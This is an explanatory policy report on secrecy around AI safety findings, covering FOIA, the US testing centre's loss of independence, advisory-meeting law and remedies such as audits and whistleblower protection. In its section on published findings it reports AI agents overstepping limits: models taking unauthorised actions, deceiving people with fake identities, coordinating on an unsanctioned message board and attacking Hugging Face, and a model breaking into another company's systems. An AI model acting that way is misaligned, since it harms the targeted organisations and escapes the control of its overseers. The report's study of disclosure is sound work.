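As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims, and the framework was still unpublished. A win in court could come too late to be much use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, while AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. FOIA could also help excluded companies without their having to file a request, because it requires agencies to publish their general policies and bars them from using an unpublished one against anyone who had no notice of it. But exemptions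 limit that rule, and a framework that is officially voluntary may not count as being used against anyone.

### Is the government's testing centre independent?

Until June 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre published some of its findings, including security weaknesses in Chinese models. It stopped that month, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes as a pause while officials carried out the new executive order. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help later researchers. By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had not resumed publishing.

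In November the Associated Press described a request that staff report informally to the White House, in a story also carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the department seems to have accepted at least part of the change.

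Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It could use both, because it has no permanent leader and, by the Associated Press's figures, a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. Transformer also reports that the White House removed a new director in April after four days, partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic, his former employer.

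When the centre published its reports, researchers could compare them with other tests of the same model, and a suspicious change would have stood out. Now nobody outside the government could tell a softened assessment from an honest one. This history doesn't prove that anybody has altered a finding.

The move could also affect what the public can request later. The offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run are subject to FOIA, but White House staff whose only job is to advise the president are not. Even in the offices FOIA covers, the government might be able to withhold more of the centre's paperwork under the presidential communications privilege, one of those it is already claiming in the lawsuit.

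### What happened when people published anyway?

Several alarming findings in 2026 reached the public within weeks. When AISI described the 19 unauthorised actions by models it was testing, it said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and that its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. Companies often say they can discuss unfinished, puzzling results like this one only in private.

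On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its models' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own account. Working from about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

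Publication may also have helped other companies find similar problems. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Irregular, the firm whose mistake had given the model internet access, said the error was the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (separate from AISI's 19 actions), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so OpenAI was probably slow to disclose some of them. Together with the Medicare breach, they show that a company can be fairly open with the public and still tell an affected organisation too late.

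These examples weaken the case for confidentiality when a model acts without permission. Readers of the AISI account learn that models may create fake identities and deceive people, but they don't get instructions that a competent criminal would need. The victims often know about the attack already. But none of these disclosures shows that a company could safely publish a working laboratory plan. Openness may also have reduced AISI's access to new models, if the companies' reported refusal to submit them was a reaction to the publicity.

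### Which laws open advisory meetings?

The main American law on private advice to the government is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. If an agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to get advice, FACA generally requires a public charter, a balanced membership, advance notice and open meetings. The agency can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must explain why in writing. The president's science and technology advisers, whom Trump has asked for a report on AI risks, work under FACA.

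The White House meeting on 4 August probably fell outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The law applies to advice that a group gives collectively, so officials can brief companies, or ask each one for its own opinion, without triggering it. The federal appeals court in Washington narrowed FACA further in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted industry in private. The court held that a committee is exempt if only officials have a vote or a veto, even if outsiders attend its meetings.

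The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 opens meetings of agencies headed by boards, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to the public. It doesn't cover the Commerce Department, the Treasury or the NSA, because each has a single head. Neither law applies to meetings of a private body such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary of homeland security exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In 2006 the department used this power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where officials and companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure could plan together in private and agree on joint advice. The department abolished the council in March 2025, and industry groups complained that companies had become more guarded. By early 2026 officials were preparing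 a replacement. A narrower protection in the 2002 law still lets a company give the department certain information about critical infrastructure without FACA applying.

Without such an exemption, officials and AI companies are safest if each company reports its own findings and nobody asks the group for a joint recommendation. That format also carries the least antitrust risk. But it excludes the joint judgement that Bostrom and colleagues recommend to counter the unilateralist's curse.

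### Which remedies repair which loss?

**Publishing the members and the rules** is the least disruptive remedy. It should barely reduce candour, because a rule about deadlines reveals nothing about a model. It mainly helps excluded companies, which can then see what to prepare for, but it also lets legislators see what kind of arrangement they are protecting. The critical infrastructure council published its charter and a list of members even though it could meet in private. The FMF publishes its members and the permitted uses of shared information, but not the agreement itself.

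Publishing the names of the trusted partners that hold an unreleased hacking model would show thieves where to look for it. The government could instead publish the criteria for choosing partners and the number of partners in each industry. The case for hiding the guest list is much weaker for an ordinary planning meeting, such as the one at Harvard in 2016.

**Anonymised summaries** give the public a general warning and give legislators some idea of which dangers are growing. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each interest-rate meeting, using phrases such as "several participants" instead of names. A forum could similarly report that two members had seen models help with hazardous laboratory work and that DNA suppliers had the details. Such a summary wouldn't have helped the people who run Australia's Medicare portal, who needed to be told directly.

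If readers know that only two of the FMF's six members are close to releasing a model, they have about an even chance of guessing which one reported a published finding. Members who expect this will share less. Combining a year's findings makes guessing harder but delays the warning. California will try annual reports of combined findings from 2027.

A **release date** lets outsiders eventually check the evidence. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix, then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. In 2025 it began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has found a flaw in a named product, but withholds the technical details. An AI forum could likewise disclose early that a danger exists and explain later how its members tested for it. The PHP2Shell case shows the risk of the early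 announcement, since people with AI tools can search very quickly once they know where to look.

The Fed's transcripts give the best estimate of how a release date affects candour. Even with a five-year delay, newcomers asked fewer questions, though they also came better prepared. Five years is a long time in AI, so a forum would probably want a shorter delay, which might have a stronger effect. Having no release date can be worse for outsiders. Under FOIA, the privilege for internal deliberations on a government document lapses only after 25 years, which for the framework would be 2051. The record of how officials and companies handled a working recipe for a weapon can have a release date, even though the recipe itself shouldn't.

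**A legislative committee with access** to the secret material would most directly solve Congress's problem. The Senate and House set up their intelligence committees in the 1970s to oversee the spy agencies. FOIA's exemptions don't authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress, although a president can still claim executive privilege. Companies could speak almost as candidly as before if the committee kept its sessions closed, but sharing the material with it would increase the risk of a leak.

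Briefings to the intelligence committees can also achieve little. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's committee, was briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, since he couldn't consult his staff, felt unable to evaluate the programme. The public first heard of it from the New York Times in 2005. An AI committee would need technical staff with security clearances, and a way to ask for publication when it thinks the executive branch is hiding too much.

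**An independent auditor** can read what the public can't and say whether the official account is accurate. METR and Redwood Research did this for the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI invited them, and a company with something worse to hide might not invite auditors. An inspector general doesn't need an invitation. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told the public that most of the information in a government threat exchange had come from a single agency, without naming the agency.

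A similar audit of the White House framework could check whether officials treat every developer alike. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against each other. The auditor could settle much of that dispute without publishing any test results. How much the audit reduces candour depends mostly on who else sees the auditor's notes. If they go to officials who can punish a company, its staff will prepare for the audit as they would for a lawsuit.

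**Whistleblower protection** is for when the other remedies fail because someone has buried the finding. It can lead to a warning for people at risk or give investigators evidence they would never have requested. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI companies who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if nobody has broken the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Such protection does little if officials are careless, as they were in Japan when they gave TEPCO the name of the engineer who had reported the company.

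Members of a forum may speak less freely if anyone in the room could report the conversation, though protecting only reports to the authorities, and not to the press, limits that problem. The law is less clear when an engineer wants to report a danger in a rival's model that they heard about under an NDA. SB 53 restrains the engineer's own employer, but the rival might still sue. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and having a model that can plan hazardous laboratory work may not be illegal. A forum could close this gap by adding a clause to its agreement that bars members from suing anyone who takes a finding to a regulator.
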